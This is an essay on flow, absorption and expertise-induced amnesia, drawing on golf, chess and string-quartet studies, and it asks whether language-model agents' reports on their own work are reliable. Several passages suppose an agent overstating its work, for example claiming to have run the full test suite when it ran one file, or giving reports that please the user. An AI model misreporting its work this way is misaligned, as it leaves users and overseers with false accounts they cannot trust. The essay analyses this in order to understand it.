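# Flow, lost self-consciousness and the reliability of a language model's reports on its own work

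## Flow, self-report and the argument from one to the other

Flow is a state of complete absorption in an activity. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the idea in 1975, in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*, after interviewing chess players, rock climbers, dancers, basketball players and surgeons about how their activity feels when it goes well. People in flow often stop thinking about themselves, and some psychologists suspect that they can later recall little of how they did the activity. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write accounts of their own work, and people act on those accounts. If absorbed people lose track of themselves, perhaps a model that has just worked smoothly through a task is also an unreliable source on how the task went.

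Whether models' accounts of their own work are unreliable is a separate question from whether anything like flow is the reason. The accounts could be unreliable for some other reason.

### What goes missing in flow

Jeanne Nakamura and Csikszentmihalyi describe the experience of flow by six characteristics:

- intense concentration on the present moment
- a merging of action and awareness, so that people do not feel separate from what they are doing
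- loss of reflective self-consciousness, meaning that people lose awareness of themselves as social actors
- a sense of control, or more exactly a sense of being able to deal with whatever comes next
- a distorted sense of time, which usually seems to pass quickly
- a feeling that the activity is rewarding in itself

They also name three conditions that help bring the state about: clear goals, immediate feedback on how one is doing, and a challenge that matches one's skill. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the "Flow" Experience*, argues that researchers should distinguish these conditions from the experience itself, which many fail to do when they measure flow. Across 42 studies, researchers used 24 different measures.

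The characteristic that matters most for self-report is the loss of reflective self-consciousness. Reflective self-consciousness is thinking about oneself as the one acting. Csikszentmihalyi (2004), in *Flow*, recalls that when he played chess as a ten-year-old during the Second World War, he forgot what was going on around him for hours, though his mind was working and he had to stay alert. In such a game, the boy might see that his bishop is under attack and look for a safe square without thinking that he is playing well or wondering whether his opponent finds him slow.

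So a person in flow is far from unconscious and, if philosophers in the phenomenological tradition are right, keeps some awareness of themselves. These philosophers distinguish reflective self-consciousness from a *pre-reflective* kind, an implicit awareness that comes with having any experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* illustrates the difference with a pain in the foot. Someone who describes the pain makes it an object of thought, but the pain was already theirs before they did so. Jean-Paul Sartre's example is a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His attention is on the cigarettes, and he may not be thinking of himself as counting, yet if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting.

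Sartre's example of a man counting shows that a person can give a correct self-report without having reflected on themselves beforehand. But the man reports while he is still counting, and he names only the activity. The example doesn't show whether he could explain an hour later that he had counted in twos, or had lost his place at seven and started again. Not every philosopher accepts the phenomenologists' theory, either. Peter Carruthers, for example, holds that a mental state has a subjective feel only in a creature able to think about its own mental states.

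Descriptions of the loss of self-consciousness in flow range from people losing "the awareness of themselves" to people merely thinking about themselves less. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares these descriptions and defends a narrow reading, in which people in flow stop taking themselves as an object. They do not describe themselves to themselves or picture themselves in the past or the future, but they keep a bodily, pre-reflective sense of being the one who acts. The paper presents a theoretical model, illustrated with remarks by climbers, dancers and yoga practitioners, so it clarifies the claim more than it establishes it.

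Csikszentmihalyi resisted the sweeping reading. His 1990 book *Flow* describes a violinist who must be aware of every movement of her fingers and of the shape of the whole piece, and a runner who follows his breathing, his muscles and his competitors. *Control, Self, and Consciousness*, an article in the journal *Zygon*, uses this passage to distinguish flow from pure automatism. A related idea in psychology is automaticity, the control of a practised skill without step-by-step attention. A driver who plans dinner on the way home shows automaticity but is not in flow, because the driver's attention is on dinner. The two can overlap, however. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues quote a climber who describes things becoming automatic and also being more concentrated. Below, *absorbed performance* means human activity with full attention on the task and little or none on oneself, whether or not the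 person enjoys it.

### How a language model writes, and what an agent adds

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training on huge amounts of text sets the weights. To write, the model takes in the text so far, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process hundreds of times for a page of prose.

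Within a round, information passes through many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these layers turn the data into progressively more abstract representations, using patterns that the model learned in training rather than rules that a programmer wrote. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Weights normally stay the same from one round to the next, while activations depend on the text being processed. Software usually keeps some activations for reuse in later rounds. Users see the text but not the weights or activations.

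A model's *context window* is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. OpenAI's definition, which *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes, covers output as well as input, so the model can draw on its own earlier sentences as well as the user's. The window has a limit, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes one common remedy, called compaction. When a long job has nearly filled the window, the model summarises the contents and continues from the summary in a fresh window. It can then no longer use anything the summary omits, unless it saved that information in a file or can look it up again.

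Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the common name for these steps, chains of thought, but this report calls them *reasoning traces*. The model produces a reasoning trace token by token, like any other text. The trace does not include the activations behind each token, though it is easy to mistake for a recording of the model's computation.

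An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. In each turn of the loop, the model writes a request, for instance to open a file or run a program. The software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model uses that result to write its next request. Eventually the model writes a closing message to the user, the *work report*, instead of another request. The software can also keep an *execution log*, a record of the requests and their results that does not depend on the model's account of them.

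### Four kinds of self-report

A self-report is any statement that a person or model makes about its own actions, reasons, performance or states. Self-reports differ a good deal in what would make them true. In an invented example, a shop's monthly sales summary leaves out every sale from the last day of the month, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent opens a file, finds a line of code that stops one day too early, changes it, runs some tests and writes a four-sentence work report.

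The opening sentence, "I changed the date comparison and ran the full test suite," reports what the agent did, so a reader can check it against the execution log without a theory of the agent's inner workings. If the log shows that the agent ran only one of twelve test files, the sentence is false.

In the next statement, "I looked at the date comparison first because only the last day's sales were missing," the agent reports *how or why it did the work*. The log can show that the agent opened that file first, but not why. The reasoning trace may contain the same explanation, which is some evidence, but the model wrote the trace too. To find out whether the clue made the difference, an investigator would have to intervene, for example by removing the clue and seeing whether the agent still opens that file first.

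"The bug is gone and nothing else has broken" is an assessment of how well the work went. Anyone competent can check it against the finished code. An agent could have a perfect record of its every step and still be wrong about this, for example if the new line works for months of 31 days but fails for February, which no test covered.

The report ends with "I was completely absorbed in this one." This is a claim about what doing the work was like, and neither the log nor the code is evidence for or against it. It is true only if there is something it is like for the model to do the work. A model trained on human writing could produce the sentence whether or not there is, because people often write such things about their own work.

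Real work reports mix these kinds freely. "I carefully checked the edge cases" is partly a description of what the agent did and partly a favourable judgement of how well it did it. A log could show that the agent checked the edge cases without showing that it did so carefully.

### The argument

The argument from flow to the unreliability of models' self-reports has three premises and a conclusion:

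1. Absorption suspends self-monitoring.
2. Performers recall poorly what they did not monitor.
3. A model's fluent work is like absorption in the relevant way.
4. So the model's later self-reports about that work are unreliable.

*Self-monitoring* in step 1 means any process that tracks one's own performance as it happens. This is broader than reflective self-consciousness, so losing reflective self-consciousness does not necessarily mean losing self-monitoring. *Eight components of flow experience*, a summary table on the website of the Hong Kong College of Family Physicians, describes the loss of self-consciousness as follows: "There is no room for relentless self-monitoring." This would be the same claim as step 1 if not for the word "relentless", which makes it much weaker. The weaker claim fits a chess player who has stopped asking how he is doing but still notices at once when he has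 blundered. Immediate feedback is one of the conditions for flow, and *Control, Self, and Consciousness* lists its combination with absent self-consciousness among the concept's internal tensions.

If step 1 holds in its strong form, it casts doubt on people's assessments of how well their work went, to the extent that these rest on judgements made during the work. It also casts doubt on their accounts of how they did it, because people find it hard to describe a method they never attended to. Csikszentmihalyi wrote in 1975 that people in flow are not actively aware of being in control, and that they usually conclude afterwards that their skills were adequate. If so, "it went well" may be an inference made afterwards, even when the person presents it as a memory.

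Step 2 concerns memory, so it bears mainly on reports of what the performer did and how or why. It does not follow from the definition of flow. A yoga practitioner who gives no thought to the past during a session may still remember the session well the next day. Where step 2 is true, it makes only reports that draw on memory less reliable. A chess player who wrote down the moves can recite the game however absorbed they were. Similarly, an agent whose context window still holds its requests and their results can check what it did, but it cannot check why in the same way, because the text does not include the activations behind its choices. Assessments can also avoid relying on memory, since the performer can go back and inspect the finished work.

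Flow research began with interviews in which people described their absorption afterwards. If they had remembered nothing about it, Csikszentmihalyi would have had little to build a theory on. A defender of step 2 therefore has to say that absorbed people lose the details of their performance but can still recall in general how it felt.

The argument applies psychologists' findings about absorbed people to models only through step 3, so if that step failed, the argument would lose its support for all four kinds of report. A model's work is fluent when it shows no visible hesitation, backtracking or checking. For the comparison with an absorbed person to hold, the work must not only look similar; some process that tracks the model's performance at other times must also stop when the work runs smoothly. A model could meet this condition without having experiences, but for reports of what the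 work was like, the comparison makes sense only if the model has experiences to report.

The conclusion is that the reports are unreliable, meaning that they are wrong often enough for a reader to need some other check. This could be true even if all three premises are false. Compaction might have removed a failed test from the context window before the agent wrote its work report. Training might have rewarded reports that please the user. A model asked for its reasons might produce the sort of reason that people usually give. None of these explanations involves absorption, so many false work reports would not, by themselves, support the argument from flow.

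If absorption makes a model's reports on its own work less accurate, the same model should report less accurately on work it did fluently than on work it often stopped to check. Finding that difference would be evidence for the explanation. The tasks would have to be of similar length and difficulty, since fluent work tends to be easy, and an easy task has fewer steps to misreport. If the reports were equally inaccurate in both cases, the cause would be something other than a flow-like state.

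## The case that absorbed performers cannot report what they did

Csikszentmihalyi argued that people lose self-consciousness in flow because the task takes up all their attention. In a 2004 talk, he estimated that people can process about 110 bits of information per second and that following one person's speech takes about 60, which is why hardly anyone can follow three people talking at once. A composer deep in a piece of music has no attention left for hunger, tiredness or trouble at home, or for thinking about himself or herself. The figures are rough, but the explanation only requires that attention is limited and that a task can use all of it. *Go with the flow*, a neuroscientific review by van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2020), gives much the same explanation, but only as a probable one.

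This fits easy tasks well, since they leave attention to spare and the mind drifts back to its own concerns. It fits tasks that are much too hard less well, because they could take up any amount of attention, yet people attempting them tend to worry about how they are doing. Perhaps they stop giving the task their full attention once nothing they try works.

The shortage of attention would also affect what people can report later, because they remember little of what they did not attend to. A pianist who gives all her attention to the music, and none to how she is playing it, remembers little about how she played. So the shortage could explain both why absorbed people don't monitor themselves and why they can't give a good account afterwards.

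### Dreyfus on expert action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar view by describing how people acquire skills. With his brother Stuart, he distinguished five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed fixed by a rule. A competent driver chooses a plan and weighs options. An expert sees what the situation calls for and does it, without rules or deliberation. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping, and thought that most skilled action is like this when nothing goes wrong.

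Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe a test on the chess master Julio Kaplan in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan had to add up numbers, presented at about one per second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. Hubert Dreyfus also liked the example of the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who began to misthrow easy balls to first base when he had time to think but still threw well when he had to hurry.

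Dreyfus argued that experts who have to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. Their account may then be sincere, and correct about the skill in general, but wrong about what they have just done. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich made a related proposal about the brain. He holds that flow relies on a skill system whose knowledge people cannot put into words, according to *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* (Khoshnoud, Alvarez Igarzábal and Wittmann, 2020).

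The Kaplan test is weak evidence for this. It involved one player, and it shows that he could play well without the kind of thinking that adding numbers requires. He might still have thought about the chess in some other way, and the test did not measure how well he could describe his games.

### What brain imaging adds

Researchers at the University of Ulm used brain scans to look for the loss of self-related thought during flow. In their first study, in 2014, 27 people did mental arithmetic in a scanner that measured blood flow through the brain (perfusion imaging). To bring about flow, software kept the sums at the edge of each person's ability. The same people also did sums that were far too easy or far too hard. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, was lower in the flow condition than in the other two. It also tended to be lower in people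 who reported more flow, but this link was not quite statistically significant.

A follow-up study used a more sensitive kind of scan and short blocks of sums. Ulrich, Keller and Grön (2016) describe its method and reanalyse its data in *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow*. Twenty-three male students worked through 27 blocks of 30 seconds, nine each for boredom, flow and overload. A boredom sum was "102 + 5". In the flow blocks, the software set each sum's difficulty by the student's performance on the previous one. After the scan, the students rated three statements for each condition on a scale from 1 to 7, saying whether they would love to do such sums again, whether the demands matched their ability, and whether they were thrilled. For each statement, the researchers doubled the flow rating, subtracted the boredom and overload ratings,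 and added the three results to get a "flow index". Across the two studies, the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotional arousal, were the only regions where a drop in activity was repeatedly associated with more reported flow.

Ulrich, Niemann and Grön (2022), in *The neural signatures of the psychological construct "flow"*, repeated the experiment with 41 new participants and found what they call decisive evidence that the drop replicated. These participants were also all men, so nobody knows yet whether the result holds for women. *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, a systematic review covering a variety of tasks, also reports lower medial prefrontal activity in flow.

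Neuroscientists connect the medial prefrontal cortex with self-related thought for several reasons. It belongs to the default-mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people turn their attention inward than when they work on an external task. Earlier imaging studies found it active when people brood about themselves. In people with depression, drugs that raise serotonin reduce both brooding and activity in the region. Ulrich and colleagues therefore looked at the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that sends serotonin to the medial prefrontal cortex. In their statistical model, the nucleus damped the region more in flow than in boredom, but not significantly more than in overload. The rest of the mechanism is unsettled. In *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow*, Ulrich, Niemann and Grön (2022) expected the medial prefrontal cortex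 to be less closely coupled during flow with the insula, a region that helps switch attention between the self and the outside world, but they did not find this.

Concluding from lower activity that people thought about themselves less is what neuroscientists call a reverse inference. It isn't safe here, because the region is also active when people judge how much something is worth to them or think about other people. The comparison with overload helps somewhat, because activity wasn't lowest for the hardest sums, as it should have been if it simply fell whenever a task got harder. But the students may have worried or given up during those sums, so part of the difference may come from extra self-related thought in overload.

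None of the three rating statements is about self-awareness, so the ratings can't confirm the inference. Half a minute of sums is also very different from the hours of chess that Csikszentmihalyi studied.

Even if the inference is right, the imaging is much stronger evidence that flow reduces reflective self-consciousness than that it suspends self-monitoring. Van der Linden and colleagues list ongoing monitoring of performance, "not necessary conscious", among the characteristics of flow. The imaging also provides no direct evidence about memory, because the students rated how the sums felt and did not have to describe how they had solved them.

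### A theory of how the self drops out

Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues explain the loss of self-consciousness with active inference, a general theory of the brain. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and keeps its errors small, either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. Formally, it minimises a quantity called free energy, *F*, which is never smaller than the surprisal of the sensory input *o*:

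*F* ≥ −log *p*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o*) is the probability the brain's model gives to the input. With logarithms to base 2, an input with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The brain also gives each prediction a weight, called its precision, which works like a degree of confidence.

On this account, a person in flow gives high precision to predictions about what they will sense when they act and how their actions will follow one another. A climber in flow is confident about how the next hold will feel and which move comes after it. The climb also demands all of the climber's attention, leaving none for comparing distant plans. Planning far ahead usually involves picturing oneself in the future, so when the planning stops, this way of thinking about oneself stops too, along with more abstract thoughts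 such as "I am a nervous climber."

Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues hold that flow inhibits mental travel into both the past and the future. Their claim is about what people can call to mind during flow, not what they remember of it afterwards. One of the dancers they quote comes closer to showing that performers cannot report what they did. The dancer talks of ending up in places during a dance and adds, "I do not know how I get here". Some musicians go further and speak of blackouts while playing.

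### What golfers remember of a putt

The best-known evidence about memory comes from golf. Many psychologists think that beginners control a skill with knowledge they can state, keeping each step in mind as they perform it. With practice, the steps merge into a single procedure and the skill becomes automatic. According to the hypothesis of expertise-induced amnesia, experts should remember less about any particular performance than beginners do, because memory for an action depends on attention to it.

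*When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints the experiments on this question that Beilock and Thomas Carr published in 2001. The first had three groups of 16: undergraduates new to golf, athletes new to golf, and members of a university golf team. Everyone putted 70 times from the same spot towards a target. Twice along the way, they wrote down the steps of a typical putt, which Beilock and Carr call a generic description. After the last putt, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them to describe that particular putt, which is an episodic description.

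The golf team listed more steps than the undergraduates for a typical putt, but fewer for the putt they had just taken. The biggest change was in assessment steps, such as reading the slope of the green. Team members listed an average of 3.7 of these for a typical putt and 1.4 for the last one. They may have skipped these steps rather than forgotten them, since a golfer doesn't need to read the green again before a seventieth putt from the same spot. Beilock and Carr therefore repeated the analysis without the assessment steps that had become unnecessary, and the pattern remained.

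The second experiment compared 36 students who had played at least two years of high-school team golf with 36 novices. This time, everyone putted from nine different spots. Half of each group used a normal putter and half used a "funny putter", with an S-shaped and oddly weighted shaft. The funny putter should make experienced golfers attend to their movements again, and so remember them. It should make little difference to novices, who attend to their movements anyway. At the end, everyone took ten more putts, and before the last one the experimenter told them to pay close attention because they would have to describe it.

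The average numbers of steps in the two experiments were as follows:

| Group | Typical putt | Last putt, no warning | Last putt, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | |
| Undergraduates new to golf | 5.6 | 7.7 | – |
| Athletes new to golf | 6.3 | 6.8 | – |
| Golf team | 8.4 | 5.6 | – |
| *Experiment 2* | | | |
| Novices, normal putter | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Novices, funny putter | 6.7 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
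| Experienced, normal putter | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Experienced, funny putter | 10.3 | 11.9 | 11.8 |

As the hypothesis predicts, experienced golfers who used the funny putter gave the longest descriptions of all, while the novices' descriptions hardly changed. This is hard to explain if experienced golfers just write short answers about particular putts. The warning also lengthened the descriptions experienced golfers gave with a normal putter, though these were still shorter than the other groups' descriptions. So the experienced golfers could notice and remember more than they normally did. Critics still object to the recall instructions.

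A shorter description is not necessarily less accurate. Beilock and Carr counted steps but did not compare them with a recording of the putt, so some of the novices' extra steps may never have happened. The golf team's descriptions suggest that the players left steps out. For their reports to be false, they would also have to fill the gaps with something, perhaps the general rules that Dreyfus suggests experts fall back on.

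Neither experiment suggests that experts lose track of how a putt turned out, even when they say little about how they made it. In the first, the golf team mentioned where the ball ended up more often than the other groups did, although every group mentioned it rarely. In the second, experience made no difference to how often people mentioned it.

### Follow-ups with golfers

Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002), in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, tested where experts' attention goes. Golfers putted while listening for a target word in a stream of spoken words. Experienced golfers putted as accurately as they did without the words. They later recognised more of the words than novices did, but remembered less about particular putts. When they used the funny putter, experienced golfers described their putts extensively, but they putted less accurately while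 listening and recognised fewer words. Novices who had trained on the task came out between untrained novices and experienced golfers. Attention is therefore a more likely explanation for how much the experienced golfers remembered about their putts, because that memory improved when their memory for the words got worse.

Other experiments suggest that attending to a practised skill or putting it into words can harm it. In a third experiment from 2001, Beilock and Carr had 54 beginners practise 270 putts, then put them under pressure by offering money for improvement. Beginners who had practised normally or while listening for a word got worse. Those who had practised in front of a video camera, and so were used to feeling watched, got slightly better. Beilock and Carr favour the explanation that pressure makes people monitor steps that they perform better without monitoring.

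In a 2008 experiment, golfers of low and intermediate skill learned an unusual putting task. Some then described their actions in detail, while others did an unrelated verbal task. When they putted again, among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their actions had more trouble returning to their earlier standard than those who had done the unrelated task. The less skilled golfers showed no such effect. One possible explanation is that memory for procedures competes with memory for facts. If so, a performer can have a skill without having a good account of it. The experiment measured how describing affected putting but did not test whether the descriptions were correct.

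### Does the finding extend to thinking?

Putting is a bodily skill, and the amnesia may not extend to intellectual work. Beilock and Carr also tested alphabet arithmetic, in which "A + 2" gives "C" because C comes two letters after A, and found that pressure did not hurt performance. They suggest that practice on this task replaces counting with remembered answers, which still enter working memory, the store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. People might therefore be able to report more about a skill of this sort than about putting.

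In a master's thesis, *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia*, Barr (2024) studied the question in chess players. Thirty players from chess clubs around the world chose moves online and described the thinking behind them. Barr divided them into six groups, by two levels of skill and three conditions. The highly skilled players had Elo ratings above 1900, and the competent players had ratings below 1400. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three times as often as the opponent. Some players had more time with normal positions, some had to play normal positions fast, and some saw pieces arranged at random, which should force experts to think harder, as the funny putter did. Barr scored each description by how many of the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's four phases of thought it mentioned. These run from sizing up the position to checking the chosen move.

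Barr concludes that expertise-induced amnesia occurs in chess. The evidence is suggestive, but the study had only thirty players across six groups, an average of five per group. The scoring scale, from 0 to 4, was coarse, and a second person independently coded the answers of only six players. The result is also hard to interpret, because strong players often recognise a good move almost at once. If a player never compared alternatives, a description that leaves out the comparison is correct and is not evidence of amnesia.

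Chess experts are also famous for remembering positions better than weaker players do. This is compatible with expertise-induced amnesia, since a player can remember the board perfectly and have little to say about how the move came to mind. But if such amnesia occurs in chess, it affects memory for the process more than memory for the position.

### Expertise is not flow

None of these memory studies reports a measure of flow. Beilock and Carr grouped people by golf experience, and Barr by chess rating. Expertise is a lasting ability, whereas flow comes and goes and depends on a match between skill and challenge. A beginner can be in flow while playing an easy piano piece that a concert pianist would find dull. A university golf team member taking a seventieth short putt from the same spot was probably closer to boredom than to flow.

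The explanations of lost self-consciousness and of expertise-induced amnesia rest on opposite assumptions about attention. Csikszentmihalyi's composer has no attention to spare. The experienced golfers in the 2002 experiment had enough to listen for words and remember them, more like a driver planning dinner on the way home. The golfers with the funny putter had to give their putting the most attention, and they remembered the most about it. They were probably not in flow either, since they were struggling with a strange club. Even so, these results give no reason to expect that close attention to a task leads to poor memory of it.

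Someone who accepts the case could reply that what performers can report depends on where their attention goes. A golfer in flow might attend to the hole and the line of the putt but hardly at all to the movement of their arms. They would be fully absorbed and still have little to report about how they made the putt. This is plausible for some activities, but the violinist in Csikszentmihalyi's own example has to be aware of every movement of her fingers.

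Researchers would have to measure flow separately from expertise to settle the matter. They could record the same performers on many occasions, ask them each time to rate how absorbed they were and describe what they did, and compare those descriptions with the recordings.

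## The case that skilled performers monitor themselves and can report

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson rejected the idea that a skill has to become automatic as it improves. He agreed that everyday skills such as tying shoelaces become automatic, and most people stop getting better at these once they can do them well enough. But a golfer who wants to keep improving has to notice what went wrong with a shot, work out why and try something different, which is hard to do with an automatic skill. According to the theory that Ericsson and Walter Kintsch published in 1995, experts therefore resist automaticity on purpose. They also learn to store information about their task in long-term memory and retrieve it quickly, so they can keep track of much more than a beginner can.

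If Ericsson was right, experts monitor themselves more than beginners do and should have more to report afterwards. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument from flow would then be wrong about experts, the people they seem to fit best.

In *Thought in Action*, the philosopher Montero (2016) argues against the common belief that thinking about what you are doing makes you do it worse. She holds that the kinds of thoughts that did no harm in practice are generally compatible with performing well. A pianist who practises a passage while listening for an even left hand can keep listening for it in the concert. One objection is that some actions seem too fast for this. Montero (2021) addresses that objection in *Consciousness and Skill*, along with the evidence on choking under pressure.

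*Cognition in Skilled Action* (Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, 2016) describes a theory called Mesh, in which thinking mostly handles strategy, because situations keep changing, and automatic processes handle much of the movement, because the mechanics stay fairly stable. A driver, for example, brakes in much the same way every day but has to respond to different traffic. In *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell apply the same idea to memory. Psychologists usually distinguish declarative memory, whose contents people can state, from procedural memory, which shows only in what people can do. If most skills never become fully automatic, declarative memory should still contribute a good deal to expert performance. Mesh therefore gives more reason to expect good reports about strategy than about movement.

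### Golfers who think aloud

Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, tested Ericsson's view against the automaticity view by listening to golfers while they putted. The 52 golfers were students at an American university, in two groups of 26. The more skilled group had an average handicap of about 4 and played some 12 hours a week. The less skilled group had an average handicap of about 23 and played about 2 hours. (A handicap is roughly the number of strokes over par that a golfer needs for a round.)

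Each golfer took 40 putts on an artificial green, half from about one metre and half from about two. They putted twice from each spot before moving to a new one. For half of the putts, the researchers added pressure by telling the golfers that a professional would check the video for swing faults and that the best scores would win up to $100. The golfers putted in silence on one trial in five so the researchers could see whether talking affected their putting.

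If skilled putting is automatic, the better golfers should have had few thoughts, and no more of them on hard putts than on easy ones. In fact they voiced more thoughts than the weaker golfers, and the length of the putt made more difference to them:

| Average thoughts per putt | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| All thoughts about the task | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Short putts | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Long putts | 4.2 | 6.4 |
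| Thoughts about strategy | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Strategy thoughts were about the putt and how to play it, such as "this is about 6 feet". Thoughts about mechanics, such as "elbow inward", came up about once per putt in both groups.

The better golfers also took longer over each putt, about 22 seconds compared with 18, so they had more time to talk. The extra time doesn't explain the whole difference, since they voiced nearly 50% more thoughts in about 20% more time. A more serious worry is that the experimenters knew which golfers were skilled and may have encouraged them to say more, as Arsal and colleagues acknowledge.

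The better golfers also voiced fewer thoughts on their second putt from a spot than on their first, while the weaker golfers showed no significant change. Perhaps Beilock and Carr's experts reported little because, after some 70 putts, they had little left to think about. In a study by John Toner and Aidan Moran, 18 expert golfers reported only about two thoughts each, but they too had just taken 15 identical putts.

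### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Arsal and colleagues also object to the instructions in the study. Beilock and Carr asked golfers to pretend that a friend had just walked in and to describe their last putt in enough detail for the friend to perform the same putt. One expert's answer consisted of steps such as looking at the target, taking the putter back and swinging through the ball. Anyone watching could have written most of this answer, which explains how to putt but includes hardly anything about what the golfer was thinking.

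Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the think-aloud method to capture the thoughts themselves. People say whatever goes through their mind during a task, without describing or explaining it. The golfers first practised on simple problems, with feedback, until they stopped explaining their thoughts. If they then fell silent for more than 20 seconds while putting, the experimenter reminded them to think out loud.

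Suppose someone multiplies 24 by 3 in their head. Thinking aloud, they might say "sixty, twelve, seventy-two". If a teacher asks them afterwards how they did it, they might say they split 24 into tens and units and multiplied each part. This explanation is clearer, but they may have worked it out only when the teacher asked. They might also give the method they learned at school instead of the one they just used, or leave out a false start they have forgotten or find embarrassing.

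Arsal and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which thinking aloud slowed people down but did not significantly change their performance, whereas having to explain did. The golfers in their own study took about four and a half seconds longer when they thought aloud, but holed about as many putts.

The method records only thoughts that people can put into words in the time they have. A putting stroke is too quick for much commentary, so most of what the golfers said probably concerns the preparation. Their silence about the stroke doesn't show that it went unmonitored.

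### What the automaticity side can answer

Thinking aloud doesn't test memory. A golfer could have six thoughts during a putt and be unable to repeat any of them a minute later. The results from Arsal and colleagues are therefore evidence against step 1, at least for skilled golfers, but they have little bearing on step 2.

Experts reported about six steps or thoughts per putt in both studies. The studies' results differ mainly because they compared experts with different groups. Beilock and Carr's novices were new to golf, while the less skilled golfers in the later study had been playing for almost six years on average. A defender of automaticity could say that these golfers had already stopped thinking through every step. That would explain why they had so few thoughts, but not why the better golfers had more.

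The instruction to imagine a friend can't fully explain the golfers' descriptions either. Beilock and Carr gave it to all of them, but when they used the odd "funny putter", the experienced golfers wrote much longer descriptions and the novices did not write more. If the experienced golfers had written more because they thought a friend would need extra help with a strange club, the novices should have done so too.

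A defender of automaticity might accept that skilled golfers think about strategy but maintain that the stroke itself is automatic. Both groups had few thoughts about mechanics, as one would expect if that were so. Arsal and colleagues similarly distinguish planning a putt from carrying it out, but they add that Beilock and Carr meant their account to cover the whole putt, including the preparation.

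Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, objects that Beilock's golfers were not true experts. In the 2002 experiment, two years of high-school team golf were enough to qualify as an expert. The same objection applies to the more skilled golfers who thought aloud, since they were also students, though good ones.

### Attentive people can still be wrong

Neither golf study compared what people said with an independent record of what they did. Research on cricket comes closer. Coaches tell batters to keep their eyes on the ball, and many experts believe they do. Bermúdez describes an eye-tracking study of three batters, one of them a professional. The batters followed the ball for about a fifth of a second after release, then looked ahead to where it would bounce, and lost sight of it near the end.

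A later study compared some of the world's best batters with good club players. The elite batters turned their heads with the ball all the way, and their eyes made a second jump, to where the ball would meet the bat. They were much more likely than the club players to see the ball as they hit it. Bermúdez concludes that the rule describes the best batters fairly well. This is generous, because their eyes still leave the ball along the way. The rule is also advice about batting in general, not a report on a particular shot. A club batter who says "I watched it all the way" is probably mistaken, however hard he was concentrating.

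*Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (Christensen and Bicknell, 2022) describes a similar mistake that Wayne Christensen made while learning mountain biking from his co-author Kath Bicknell, a highly experienced rider. He could solve fairly complex problems as he rode, changing or abandoning a strategy partway through, which supports Mesh. But he failed to carry out an important technique that he understood and thought he was using, until Bicknell noticed and corrected him. This is a single case, and he was not an expert, but it shows that a person can monitor their own performance and still give a sincere report of it that is wrong.

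### Absorption in a string quartet

Golfers thinking aloud on an artificial green may not have been absorbed at all. The philosopher Simon Høffding studied people who often are. For *A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption*, he followed the Danish String Quartet for several years and interviewed its four members about what playing is like. He distinguished five kinds of absorption:

- In *standard absorption*, the usual state, the music runs smoothly and leaves room to think and to notice what is going on in the hall.
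- In *mind-wandering not-being-there*, the musician plays on autopilot while thinking about something else. The quartet call this "going to Netto", because they might be thinking about their shopping.
- In *frustrated playing*, something like pain or an accident gets in the way, and the musician struggles to get back to normal.
- In *ex-static absorption*, the musician seems to look down on the whole performance, with heightened perception and a feeling of control.
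- In *absorbed not-being-there*, the musician is "completely gone" and can remember almost nothing afterwards.

Only the last kind involves a blackout, and it is the rarest. Ex-static absorption occurs to some degree in almost every concert. The violist, Asbjørn Nørgaard, compares himself in this state to a commander deploying troops. He takes in many parts of the music at once and registers the audience without being distracted by it. He calls himself both less conscious and much more conscious, so his ordinary self-awareness has changed in some way, but he is clearly keeping track of the performance. The musicians often reflected while they played, so Høffding ended up arguing against Dreyfus's view that experts act without thinking, which he had expected the interviews to confirm.

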